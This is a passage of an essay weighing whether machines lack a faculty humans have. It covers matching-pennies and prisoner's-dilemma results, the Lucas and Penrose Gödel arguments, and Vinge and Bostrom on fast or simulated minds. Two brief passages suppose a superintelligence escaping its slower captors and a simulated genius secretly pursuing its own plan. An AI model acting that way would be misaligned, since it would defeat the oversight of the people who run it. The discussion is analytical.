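Staying level achieves little here, because both drivers may score nothing from then on. The rule fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to another. An opponent who knows that the imitator will play rock plays paper, then scissors against the copied paper, and wins every round. Duersch and colleagues proved that the imitator's losses can grow without limit only in games that contain such a cycle.

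### Small machines against large ones

Tossing a coin protects Anna in matching pennies, but people are bad at producing random sequences in their heads. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) calculates how much a player loses when she has too little randomness. If Anna has only 90 tosses for 100 rounds, an ideal opponent who knows how she turns tosses into moves will win at least ten pennies from her on average.

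Ninety tosses have 2⁹⁰ possible outcomes, so the opponent starts with a list of 2⁹⁰ sequences that Anna might play. In each round he bets on the move that most of the remaining sequences have next, then crosses out the sequences that her actual move rules out. When the list splits evenly, his bet is a guess, but her move halves the list. This can happen at most 90 times, which leaves ten rounds in which he knows her move. He does at least as well when the splits are uneven.

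No real opponent could search a list of more than 10²⁷ sequences. Budinich and Fortnow showed that when both players have realistic limits on their computing power, Anna can stretch a much shorter run of true randomness into moves that Ben can't usefully predict. This works only if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and modern cryptography also depends on their existence. Ben may therefore have a far faster computer than Anna and still gain almost nothing from it.

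*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991 working paper; journal version 1993) studies the case where the simple player can't toss a coin at all during the game. Each side chooses a finite automaton before the match, at random if it likes, and the two machines then repeat a zero-sum game forever. The smaller machine has n states and the larger has Q(n), a number that depends on n. The paper gives two results on what happens as n grows.

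- If log Q(n)/n tends to zero, the value of the match tends to the value of a single round between ordinary players. The larger side's advantage disappears. This covers every polynomial, so a machine with n¹⁰ states gains almost nothing over one with n states when n is large enough.
- If Q(n) grows exponentially fast enough, the larger side does as well as if it saw each of its opponent's moves in advance. In matching pennies it wins virtually every round.

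In *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (2008), Neyman and Spencer found how many states a machine needs for its advantage over a smaller machine with n states to become total. In matching pennies, the threshold is about 2ⁿ. With 1.999ⁿ states, the larger machine already wins close to a penny a round, and with 2.001ⁿ its winnings approach a full penny a round as n grows.

The smaller side can defend itself by tossing a coin n times before the match, keeping the results secret, and building a machine that plays them over and over regardless of what its opponent does. The larger machine starts each repetition in one of its Q(n) states, and that state is its only record of earlier rounds. Ben-Porath showed that, from any one starting state, the larger machine does clearly better than the game's value against only a tiny share of the possible sequences, and that this share shrinks exponentially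 as n grows. The sum of these shares over all Q(n) states is still negligible unless Q(n) itself grows exponentially.

Secrecy is essential to this defence. A machine with n states can beat any single n-state machine whose design is known by keeping in step with it. Makarov (2020) proves in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* that n² states are enough even if the opponent's starting state is secret. He also considered the hardest case, where only the opponent's size is known. A machine that wins all but finitely many rounds against every n-state machine needs at least about 2ⁿ states, and at most 2ⁿ multiplied by a polynomial in n.

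His argument for the lower limit can be worked out exactly for n = 10. Of the 1,024 sequences of ten heads and tails, 34 repeat a shorter pattern, such as heads-tails five times. The other 990 each need their own states in the larger machine. His formulas and Ben-Porath's earlier method, which he improved on, give these sizes.

| States in the smaller machine | Fewest states that could beat every such machine | Enough by Makarov's construction | Enough by Ben-Porath's method |
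|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | at least 990 | about 800 million | about 10²⁵ |
| 100 | at least 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 2 × 10⁴⁰ | about 10⁴³⁴ |

These figures make the smaller machine look safer than it is. A computer with 100 bits of memory, less than a short text message takes up, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and 134 bits are enough for Makarov's construction. The 100-state machine needs fewer than seven bits to record its current state, but its rules also contain a secret of 100 tosses, which takes 100 bits to store and isn't included in the count of states. The larger machine therefore needs little more memory than the smaller machine's secret takes up. The smaller machine's protection comes from that secret, which a rival with an ordinary notebook could write down.

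Winning in the end may also take a very long time. Makarov's larger machine tries one possible pattern after another, moving on whenever it loses a round, so it could lose around 10³⁰ rounds to a 100-state opponent before it starts to win for good. An opponent with unlimited memory is much quicker. Neyman and Spencer report that it can predict a k-state machine almost perfectly if the match lasts much longer than k log k rounds, a number in the hundreds for a 100-state machine. Neyman conjectured that it gains almost nothing in much shorter matches. If Anna can toss a coin in every round, she has no hidden pattern for her opponent to discover, so the length of the match doesn't matter.

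### Memory and extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In most contests outside gambling, both sides can gain or both can lose, which gives a limited player other ways to hold its own. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a player restricted to finite automata against one with no limits. In a zero-sum game, the unlimited player can limit the automaton to the result it would get if its every move were known in advance. In other games, however, the weaker player can sometimes "blackmail" the stronger one. Chicken shows how this might work. If one driver is a machine that can only drive straight, a rational opponent who discovers this will swerve, because swerving earns 1 point and crashing earns none, and the machine will get 4 points every time.

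The best-studied game of this type is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

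Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that when two players repeat the same game indefinitely, a player gains no advantage by remembering more rounds than the opponent. Suppose Xenia remembers only the last round and has a fixed probability of cooperating after each of its four possible outcomes. Yusuf gains no advantage over her by remembering a thousand rounds.

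1. Xenia's next move depends only on the last round and on chance. Nothing that happened earlier gives Yusuf any further information about it.
2. Yusuf's next move may depend on all thousand rounds. But for each outcome of the last round, there is some overall proportion of occasions on which he goes on to cooperate.
3. Imagine a forgetful player who cooperates at random in those same proportions. Every combination of moves would come up as often as it does with Yusuf.
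4. Scores depend only on how often each combination comes up, so both players would score exactly the same.

For example, suppose Yusuf follows a complicated rule that leads him to cooperate after 70% of the rounds in which both players cooperated. He might as well forget the rule and cooperate with a probability of 70% after each such round.

This is consistent with the contests between machines, in which a large enough memory wins. A machine playing a secret sequence has a hidden state, and its earlier moves are evidence about that state. Xenia has no hidden state that Yusuf could infer with a better memory. The proof doesn't show that she will do well, though. If her fixed strategy is to cooperate every time, Yusuf can defect every time and take 5 points a round, which requires no memory. The proof also doesn't show that Yusuf could have found the right simple strategy without a good memory,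 since he may have to watch Xenia for a long time to learn her probabilities.

Press and Dyson also found that a player with such a short memory can extort points from an opponent. In one of their examples, Xenia cooperates with the following probabilities.

| What happened in the last round | Xenia's points | Yusuf's points | Chance that Xenia cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
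| Xenia cooperated, Yusuf defected | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Xenia defected, Yusuf cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Xenia calculates the fractions from the scores in the round just played. She takes the number of points by which her own score exceeds 1 and subtracts three times the number by which Yusuf's does. The four outcomes give −4, −13, 7 and 0. She then adds 1/26 of the result to 1 if she has just cooperated, or to 0 if she has just defected, to get her chance of cooperating in the next round. Over a long match the amounts she adds must average zero, because the rate at which she cooperates can't go on rising or falling for ever. The results of the subtraction must therefore average zero too, which means that, however Yusuf plays, Xenia's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as his does.

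| What Yusuf does | Xenia's average | Yusuf's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

If Yusuf keeps adjusting his play to raise his own score, he ends up cooperating every time, and Xenia gets more than the 3 points she would get from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson ran ten simulations of a harsher strategy, with the ratio set at five to one. In all ten, the extortioner ended with her maximum score of 3.94 and her opponent with 1.59, but Press and Dyson had no proof that this always happens.

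They argued that Yusuf can do better only if he has a theory of mind, by which they meant that he sees Xenia as someone with her own strategy, which she might change in response to him. He can then refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their scores, in the hope that she will settle for a fairer share. If she has fixed her strategy and, as they put it, "gone to lunch", his refusal only loses him points.

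This result is the closest game theory comes to supporting the missing-faculty argument. The better a player without a theory of mind is at searching for a higher score, the more he gives away. But the mathematician Shulman (2012) pointed out in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a very simple rule, tit for tat, also resists extortion. A player following it needs no theory of mind. He cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Against Xenia, this soon leads to mutual defection, just as a deliberate refusal would, and if she starts to cooperate, so does he. Shulman added that a player who "switches strategies" to influence an opponent could equally be following a single strategy with a long memory.

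### More than one opponent

Shulman's main complaint was that enthusiasts for extortion had confused winning matches with doing well overall. Tit for tat can never finish a match ahead of its opponent by more than a trivial margin, if at all. It became famous for scoring well against many opponents, because it got a long run of 3s with everyone who was willing to cooperate. Shulman describes a tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin with about twenty strategies, including an extortion strategy with a ratio of two to one. The extortion strategy came second in matches won, behind the strategy of always defecting, and second to last in total points, ahead of only that same strategy.

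Extortion does still worse in a population where successful strategies spread, because extortioners eventually meet one another and get 1 point each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) examines a related strategy, also described by Press and Dyson, that holds any opponent to a fixed score, in this case 2. Its opponent is a rule called Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The controlling strategy beats Pavlov 2.45 to 2. But two Pavlov players get 3 each, while two controllers get 2 each. In an evenly split population, Pavlov players therefore average 2.5 and controllers only about 2.2. Pavlov drove the controlling strategy to extinction from every starting mixture that Adami and Hintze tried.

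Adami and Hintze found, however, that players using the controlling strategy can survive if they recognise and cooperate with one another. Against players who always defect, they take over as long as they start with more than a fifth of the population. Adami and Hintze expected this advantage to be short-lived, since opponents would evolve to counteract the recognition, for instance by imitating the sign the controllers used.

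A longer memory also becomes useful when there is more than one opponent. In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2020), Glynatsi and Knight generated 152 random pairs of opponents who remembered only the last round. For each pair, they looked for the best single strategy with the same short memory, and for the best one that could also use the opponent's first two moves. The strategy with the longer memory never did worse and often did better. The opening moves contain clues about which of the two opponents a player is facing, and a player who has forgotten them must treat both alike. This result is compatible with Press and Dyson's proof, which concerns a single opponent. Glynatsi and Knight also found that the best strategies were often not extortionate.

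It is less clear how much memory matters in practice. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran more than 45,000 tournaments with line-ups drawn from 195 strategies. In tournaments without random errors and with a fixed number of rounds, ten of the fifteen best strategies came from machine learning, though their developers had trained them against many of the same opponents, which makes the result less impressive. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who organised the first such tournaments around 1980, had advised players not to be too clever. Glynatsi and colleagues replaced this with "It's ok to be clever". Yet strategies that remembered more of the match tended to rank only slightly better, with a correlation of about 0.1. Tit for tat, which won both of Axelrod's tournaments, was not among the top fifteen in any type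 of tournament, and no strategy was best in all of them.

### Who chooses the game

These results refute step 3 for a class of contests in which intelligence of any kind, including kinds that people lack, is useless against a fair coin. They don't show how common such contests are. Matching pennies is unusual because knowledge gives a player no advantage in it, and a more capable rival has good reason to propose a different game. Anna can protect herself against the uneven stakes, without any algebra, by insisting on swapping roles with Ben after every round, which makes the game symmetric. Swapping colours at chess doesn't help a beginner much against a master, though, because the number of possible plans is enormous and the beginner sees only the moves the master makes, not the replies he had ready for other moves.

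Step 4 has a more serious problem, because it treats avoiding defeat by a rival as the same thing as matching the rival's results. Suppose a third player, Carl, joins Anna and Ben at the original stakes and shows heads every time. Each pair plays 100 rounds. Anna tosses her coin every round and breaks even, on average, with both of the others. Ben also breaks even with Anna, but he notices Carl's habit and wins 100 pennies from him. On average, Ben therefore finishes 100 pennies ahead of Anna, even though he gains nothing from playing her.

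## The claim that mathematicians have a faculty no machine can have, 1961–1996

A simple player can protect itself at matching pennies by tossing a coin, but success in mathematics seems to depend on the mind of whoever attempts it. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that it depends on a faculty no machine can have. This reverses the usual roles in the missing-faculty argument, since people have the faculty and machines lack it. The physicist Roger Penrose took up the idea in two popular books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

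### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that for every consistent formal system that can handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, there is a true sentence about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

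Gödel gave every formula and proof its own code number. Checking whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another is then a routine calculation, so statements about what the system can prove become statements about numbers. He used this to construct a sentence, usually called G, which means that no number codes a proof of G.

1. Suppose the system proves G. Then some number codes that proof. The system can do the routine calculation, so it can also prove that this number codes a proof of G, which contradicts G.
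2. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G.
3. In that case no number codes a proof of G, which is exactly what G means. So G is true.

G has the same logical form as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Each makes a claim about infinitely many numbers, and a patient person could check the claim for any one of them. The system can prove that 1 does not code a proof of G, that 2 does not, and so on for each number, but it can't prove that no number does.

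The system can also reproduce this reasoning, and so prove that if it is consistent, then G is true. If it could prove that it is consistent, it could therefore prove G. This gives Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, drew his conclusion about minds in four steps.

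1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a finite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. Anyone could write these down as rules and axioms. Whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
3. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
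4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

An engineer could add the machine's Gödel sentence to its axioms. Lucas replied that this makes a second machine, with its own Gödel sentence. The engineer might then program the machine to find its Gödel sentence, add it, and repeat this forever. But a finite rule generates all these extra axioms, so the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first name a definite machine, and Lucas then finds a truth it cannot prove.

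He can do so only if he understands the machine, and that gets harder as the game goes on. In 1939 Alan Turing showed that adding such sentences to arithmetic through a long enough infinite series of stages would yield every truth of the same logical form as G. But no procedure fixed in advance can carry out all the stages, as Penrose and the logician Solomon Feferman agree in Feferman's review *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). Nobody has shown that a mind can carry them all out either, though Lucas would count the limit on procedures as a victory for the mind.

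### Gödel's more cautious conclusion

According to the philosopher Wilfried Sieg, Gödel held in 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians. In a 1951 lecture, however, Gödel inferred only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve, or both. The problems he had in mind concern whole-number solutions to equations.

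If a consistent machine could prove exactly what human mathematicians could ever prove, its Gödel sentence would be true, but no human could ever prove it. So either there is no such machine, as Lucas thought, or people are cognitively closed to some truths of arithmetic. Gödel believed that both alternatives counted against materialism, as the philosopher Peter Koellner explains, but he did not claim that his theorems alone ruled out such a machine.

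Even this conclusion has critics, and Avron (2020) lists several. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who thought it far from obvious what it would mean to say that someone's mind is a finite machine. The conclusion also concerns an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and never makes a mistake, unlike any real competitor.

### Penrose's versions

In a reply to nine reviewers, Penrose (1996) recalled learning Gödel's theorem from a lecture course in Cambridge in 1952–53. Until then he had been close to believing that the mind was a computer. The theorem changed his view because it showed him how to go beyond any set of rules that he could trust.

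In the first of his two arguments, he concludes that mathematicians do not discover truths by following an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that everything it yields is true. If they knew that their algorithm was sound, they would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, but a sound algorithm cannot yield its own Gödel sentence. This conclusion is more modest than Lucas's, since mathematicians might still be following a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

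The second argument was also meant to rule that out. Let F be a formal system that captures every method of proof people could ever use.

1. A mathematician doesn't know whether she is F, but reasons that if she is, F must be sound, because people trust their methods of proof.
2. She adds the statement "I am F" to the system and calls the result F′. If she is F, then F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is then true, and F′ cannot prove it.
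4. But she has just worked out that this sentence is true if she is F, and F′ should contain everything she can work out from that assumption.
5. So she is not F.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) rejected step 1 in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, arguing that a mind which is certain of its own soundness falls into contradiction. The contradiction arises whether or not the mind is a computer, so it cannot show that people aren't computers. Penrose answered that there is no contradiction if the mind judges only whether particular programs will run forever. His example of a mind that can safely trust itself is an imaginary oracle that gives the right answer about every program. This shows that self-trust can be coherent, but not that people resemble the oracle. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that Penrose's argument requires concepts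 of truth and provability that apply to statements containing those same concepts. He built a formal system with such concepts and could prove Gödel's either-or conclusion in it, but Penrose's argument fails there.

Penrose assumed that the brain obeys physical laws, so he concluded that if mathematicians can do something no computer can, those laws must include a process no computer could simulate. He expected to find this process in a theory of how a quantum system that could be in several states ends up in one, though he admitted that nobody had yet discovered such a theory. He suggested that the brain uses this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

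Maudlin pointed out in *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995) that everything a person says or writes in a lifetime is finite, so some program could reproduce all of it. Observing mathematicians could therefore never establish that they do something uncomputable. Penrose replied that such a program would need to store impossibly many answers, and that whoever stored them would have to understand mathematics. This is a fair answer to anyone who hopes to build the program, but it leaves human mathematicians with only a practical advantage, which a better program might remove.

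If Penrose is right about the brain, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same physical process. Lucas similarly wrote that if a very complicated artificial system answered its own Gödel question, we should say that its makers had created a mind, and that it was no longer a machine in his sense. Both views therefore allow that people could face an artificial rival with the same faculty.

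### Errors in Penrose's logic

Feferman found a series of technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, including the claim that a consistent system stays consistent when we add an axiom stating that it is consistent. Suppose we take ordinary arithmetic and add the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. The result is still consistent, because arithmetic can't disprove the axiom. But if we add a second axiom stating that this enlarged system is consistent, we get a contradiction, because the second axiom implies that arithmetic is consistent.

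Penrose accepted the corrections and said that none of them affected his main arguments. Feferman agreed that the errors did not by themselves refute Penrose's conclusions. But his assessment was still damaging, because he too thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible and said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction.

### How a mathematician knows that the sentence is true

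The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the most important objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Gödel's reasoning proves only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. The mathematician gets further than the machine only if she knows the machine is consistent. For a machine that does a great deal of mathematics, finding this out might be harder than any problem she could give it.

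Lucas thought informal grounds were enough for us to accept our own consistency. He argued that we have to assume we are consistent in order to think at all, and that we can resolve to give up any belief that leads to a contradiction. But informal confidence has misled mathematicians before. Lucas mentions early set theory, which seemed obvious until it turned out to be inconsistent. When mathematicians do have good reasons to think a system consistent, they can often set them out as a proof in a stronger system. For instance, they can prove in set theory that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. A machine that uses set theory can give the same proof, so the mathematician's insight puts her ahead of the weaker system but not of machines in general.

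In *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995), a review of Penrose's book, the computer scientist Daryl McCullough applied Penrose's argument to Penrose himself, using the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If Penrose held it as an unassailable belief, it would be false. So if all his unassailable beliefs are true, other people can see that the sentence is true, but he can't unassailably believe it. Nobody would conclude that other people have a faculty Penrose lacks. Penrose called the comparison a travesty, because his argument concerned the methods that all mathematicians share and not one man's beliefs. Yet the same thing happens between machines, since a second machine with stronger axioms can prove the first one's Gödel sentence. What the first machine lacks depends on its relation to the question, so it isn't a faculty in the sense used in step 1 of the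 missing-faculty argument.

### Machines that do not know their own program

Lucas's opponent in the game has to name a definite machine. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that people might be machines without being able to discover which ones. In that case nobody could write down the human Gödel sentence, let alone see that it was true. At most, Lucas had shown that if people are consistent machines, they cannot know their own program well enough to prove it sound.

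Penrose thought an unknowable program very unlikely. He argued that natural selection would not have favoured an algorithm for subtle mathematics, because our ancestors survived by hunting and finding shelter. It could only have favoured a general ability to understand, which he believed was not computational. The second half of this argument assumes what he was trying to prove, because a general ability that evolved for other purposes might be an algorithm, and an unreliable one.

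Penrose also considered robots that learn mathematics. Perhaps nobody could follow the program a robot ended up with, but its builders would know how they had trained it. He argued that they could in principle work out from this which mathematical claims such robots would firmly assert. That would not be enough to establish that the claims are true. The companies that train language models have a complete record of every number in the finished program, but they can't tell from it whether everything the model firmly asserts is true. Gödel's theorem therefore gives them only another conditional conclusion, about what follows if those assertions are all true.

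### Mathematicians who make mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so it has no unprovable truth for a mathematician to find.

Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. This is a good answer if Putnam's suggestion is taken literally. In his review *Penrose is Wrong* (1995), the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued for a milder version, using the example of Alfred Kempe's mistaken proof that four colours are enough for any map. Penrose answered that such errors are correctable. He was interested in the ideal of correct proof that mathematicians try to reach, and asked how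 computers could approach an ideal that lies beyond computation.

A very simple machine can eventually settle the Gödel sentence of any consistent system if it is allowed to correct its mistakes. The machine goes through all possible computer programs, lists each one as running forever, and tests them by running each for a few steps at a time in rotation. Whenever a program stops, the machine removes it from the list. It makes infinitely many mistakes but corrects them all, and the programs that do run forever stay on the list. This settles the Gödel sentence because that sentence is true exactly if a program that searches for a proof of it runs forever. Putnam studied machines of this general type in 1965.

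Lucas's claim that a fallible, self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results is true of machines whose final opinions another machine could list, but no machine could list the final opinions of this one. It is still a very poor mathematician, because it can never determine which of its surviving announcements are true. Penrose might say that mathematicians can usually tell, given time, whether an argument is correct, but a machine can do the same once they have written the argument out as a formal proof.

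### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that an AI system cannot be accurate, be trusted, and reason at human level all at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if its users assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem to which a person has a provably correct solution.

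In the simplest version of Panigrahy and Sharan's proof, a program asks the AI whether the program itself will stop. If the AI answers yes, the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once. An accurate AI can't answer yes, because doing so would make the answer false. So the program stops, and a user who trusts the AI can prove that it does. Panigrahy and Sharan obtain a similar limit for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers.

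They say they are not trying to separate people from all AI. The user's proof assumes that the AI is accurate, and a second AI could give the same proof from the same assumption. If the program asked the user its question instead, an AI that trusted the user could solve the problem, but the user could not.

In *Provability of Consistency*, the logician Sergei Artemov (2026) argues instead that machines can establish their own consistency. He starts from the fact that any actual proof is finite. He gives a procedure that takes any proof in ordinary arithmetic and constructs a second proof, also in arithmetic, that the first does not end in a contradiction. That the procedure always works can also be proved in arithmetic. Artemov holds that this is all David Hilbert, who first called for consistency proofs, meant by consistency, and that it weakens Lucas and Penrose's argument.

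It only partly undercuts them. Artemov agrees that Gödel's own sentences remain unprovable, so Lucas still has a truth that the machine cannot produce. Artemov also admits that a worthless procedure could pass the same formal test. Given a proof that ended in a contradiction, it would derive the required result from the contradiction. He excludes such procedures by judging informally which proofs are genuine, and notes that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem needs a similar judgement. A follower of Lucas could reply that machines lack this kind of judgement, though neither Gödel's theorem nor Artemov's shows that they do.

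### The sentences mathematicians compete over

Even if all these objections fail and mathematicians do have a faculty no machine can have, it would not follow that machines must lose at mathematics. In 1950 Turing had already called a person's success with a Gödel sentence a "petty triumph" over one particular machine. Lucas replied that the issue was whether minds and machines are the same, not which of them is superior. He conceded that the question the machine cannot answer is "niggling, even trivial", and that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect.

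A Gödel sentence of this kind is about the machine's own proofs, and few mathematicians would care about it outside discussions of machines. The work they compete over seldom needs anything like it. Feferman reports that logicians have carried out most everyday mathematics in relatively weak formal systems. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem of all, also has a formal proof, which an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI model Claude published in November 2026. The proof runs to 17 million lines, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*.

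Incompleteness sometimes affects questions that mathematicians care about. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they can neither prove nor refute it. But mathematicians can't simply see whether it is true, the way Lucas's mathematician can see that a Gödel sentence is true, and they disagree about whether it has a definite answer.

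Step 3 therefore fails here even if we grant steps 1 and 2. Judges could set a competition of 100 open problems and add the machine's own Gödel sentence as a free point for the mathematician. If the machine solved 60 of the problems and the mathematician solved 40, the machine would win 60 to 41.

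## Whether speed, numbers or better thinking separates minds, 1993–2022

A machine that solves 60 problems while a mathematician solves 40 may only be working faster. In that case, step 2 of the missing-faculty argument fails, because the mathematician could catch up with more time or more colleagues. From the 1990s, people who expected machines to surpass humans argued about whether the machines would be faster, more numerous, or better at thinking in some way that neither more time nor more people could match.

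### A dog's mind at high speed

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used "weak superhumanity" to mean a mind like ours that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he found it hard to say what. To suggest the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, greatly sped up, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of life. He didn't answer, but evidently thought it would not.

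He was probably right, but the example is weaker evidence about dogs than it seems, because a person who spent a thousand years alone, with no language, books or teachers, might not have many insights either. Vinge thought extra time is of limited use to a mind that can't grow. He wrote that after a few thousand years such a mind would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. In 1998 he added that people copied into faster computers would "not become much greater within themselves", even if outsiders found them superhuman.

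Numbers don't seem to help dogs either. By a common estimate, there are about 700 million dogs in the world, which together live more than a thousand years of dog life every minute. But each puppy starts from almost nothing, so this doesn't test what one very old dog might learn.

Speed alone can decide a contest. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors. The prisoner can do a year of planning while the captors experience 32 seconds, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. The prisoner and his captors differ only in degree, since they could think of everything he thinks of if they had the time.

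### Twenty poodles and a Turing machine

In October 1997 Bostrom, then a doctoral student, posted a half-serious message titled *Genius dogs* to the Extropians list, an email group for enthusiasts of radical technology (Bostrom, 1997). He asked whether a human brain or a dog's brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. A person with enough paper, time and patience can carry out any computation, he reasoned, so a fast enough person could be a superintelligence by running the right program. He then described a way to get dogs to do the same.

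1. Train twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw. The lights are the input to a Turing machine and the pushes are its output.
2. Copy the dogs' brains into an enormous computer and let the copies run up and down a virtual tape. The tape carries the instructions, so the dogs don't have to remember them.
3. At each step, go by what most of the dogs do, and give any dog that disagrees a virtual electric shock.
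4. Use this machine to run a program for general intelligence, or one that simulates the brain of a human genius.

Bostrom wanted twenty dogs because one dog would get bored and make mistakes, but twenty would not all get bored at once. If each dog independently got one step in twenty wrong, half or more of them would be wrong on the same step only about once in 90 million steps. With forty dogs, it would be about once in two million billion steps. Adding minds can therefore make a group far more reliable than any of its members, but this group will never have an idea that the program on the tape didn't produce.

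Other members of the list objected that the dogs would not be geniuses. The programmer Hal Finney (1997) wrote that the simulated intelligence would be a new entity, so the dogs could create a superintelligence without being one. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), later known for his warnings about AI, said that the program is intelligent whether a human, a dog or a computer carries out the steps. Anders Sandberg (1997) compared the dogs to neurons, which aren't intelligent individually. He added that speeding up a mind lets it solve more problems in a given time but doesn't improve its solutions. All three were applying a familiar reply to the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

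Bostrom agreed the next day that only the whole system would be superintelligent. The exchange therefore settles one point about step 2. If a rival's thinking is computable, a person with the rival's program and unlimited time and paper can reach any result the rival can. But that person need not understand the result, and would not have the program unless someone supplied it.

It also matters whether the simulated genius is a tool or another competitor. A woman who simulates a genius on paper can stop whenever she likes, but while she continues, she can't tell from the symbols whether it is working on her problem or on some plan of its own.

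Simulation makes neither the woman nor the poodles geniuses, but only the woman could use the program without help. She can read the rules and follow them, while the dogs need someone to train them, prepare the tape and interpret the output.

### Thinking for as long as it takes

Finney also wondered what a person could achieve if her own reasoning ran a million times faster. In a June 1996 debate on the list, he had argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long or hard she thought.

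Taken literally, this is doubtful. An immortal clerk who wrote out every possible page of text would eventually write one stating the equations of general relativity. But with 30 symbols and 1,000 characters to a page, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ pages, far more than any physical being would have time to write. The clerk would also have to recognise the right page. She could check a mathematical proof line by line against the rules, but to check a theory of gravity she would have to work out its predictions and compare them with observations, which might take some of the insight she lacks.

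If the time test allows such searches, almost any achievement that someone can check becomes a matter of degree. The test is useful for real competitors only if it has a time limit, even one as long as the lifetime of the universe.

Finney proposed an experiment in which average people would get hard problems from the tests of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, and as much time as they wanted to solve them. He worried that cheating would be hard to prevent. If most of them eventually solved the problems, speed would explain much of the difference in scores. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because some might have given up or settled on a plausible wrong answer. Nobody in the exchange reported trying the experiment.

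Bostrom's bolder hypothesis was that a person of normal intelligence who knew the basics of programming could learn in less than a week how to program an arbitrarily powerful computer to be superintelligent. He thought that a method for producing intelligence might fit on the back of an envelope, and that a clever person might discover one in an afternoon. The method would be too inefficient for anyone to use; it might, for instance, simulate the evolution of life on Earth until a genius appeared. If he was right, people lack computing power rather than some deep idea, but the computer would still do the thinking.

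### How slow a simulation by hand would be

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) contradicts Bostrom's starting point. It states that computers can run any algorithm a person uses, but people can't emulate some of the algorithms that computers run. Bostrom is right that people could emulate them in principle, but simple arithmetic shows why they can't in practice.

Bostrom was preparing *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) when he posted the poodle recipe. The paper compares estimates of the brain's processing power, a fairly low one being 10¹⁴ operations per second. On that estimate, someone simulating a genius's brain by hand at one operation per second would need about three million years to reproduce one second of thought.

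A language model is a more practical example. Suppose a model contains 100 billion numbers, called weights, and uses each one once for every word or piece of a word that it writes. Each use takes about one multiplication and one addition. If a person working on paper did both in ten seconds, which is fast, they would need 32,000 years per word. An answer of 1,000 words would take 32 million years.

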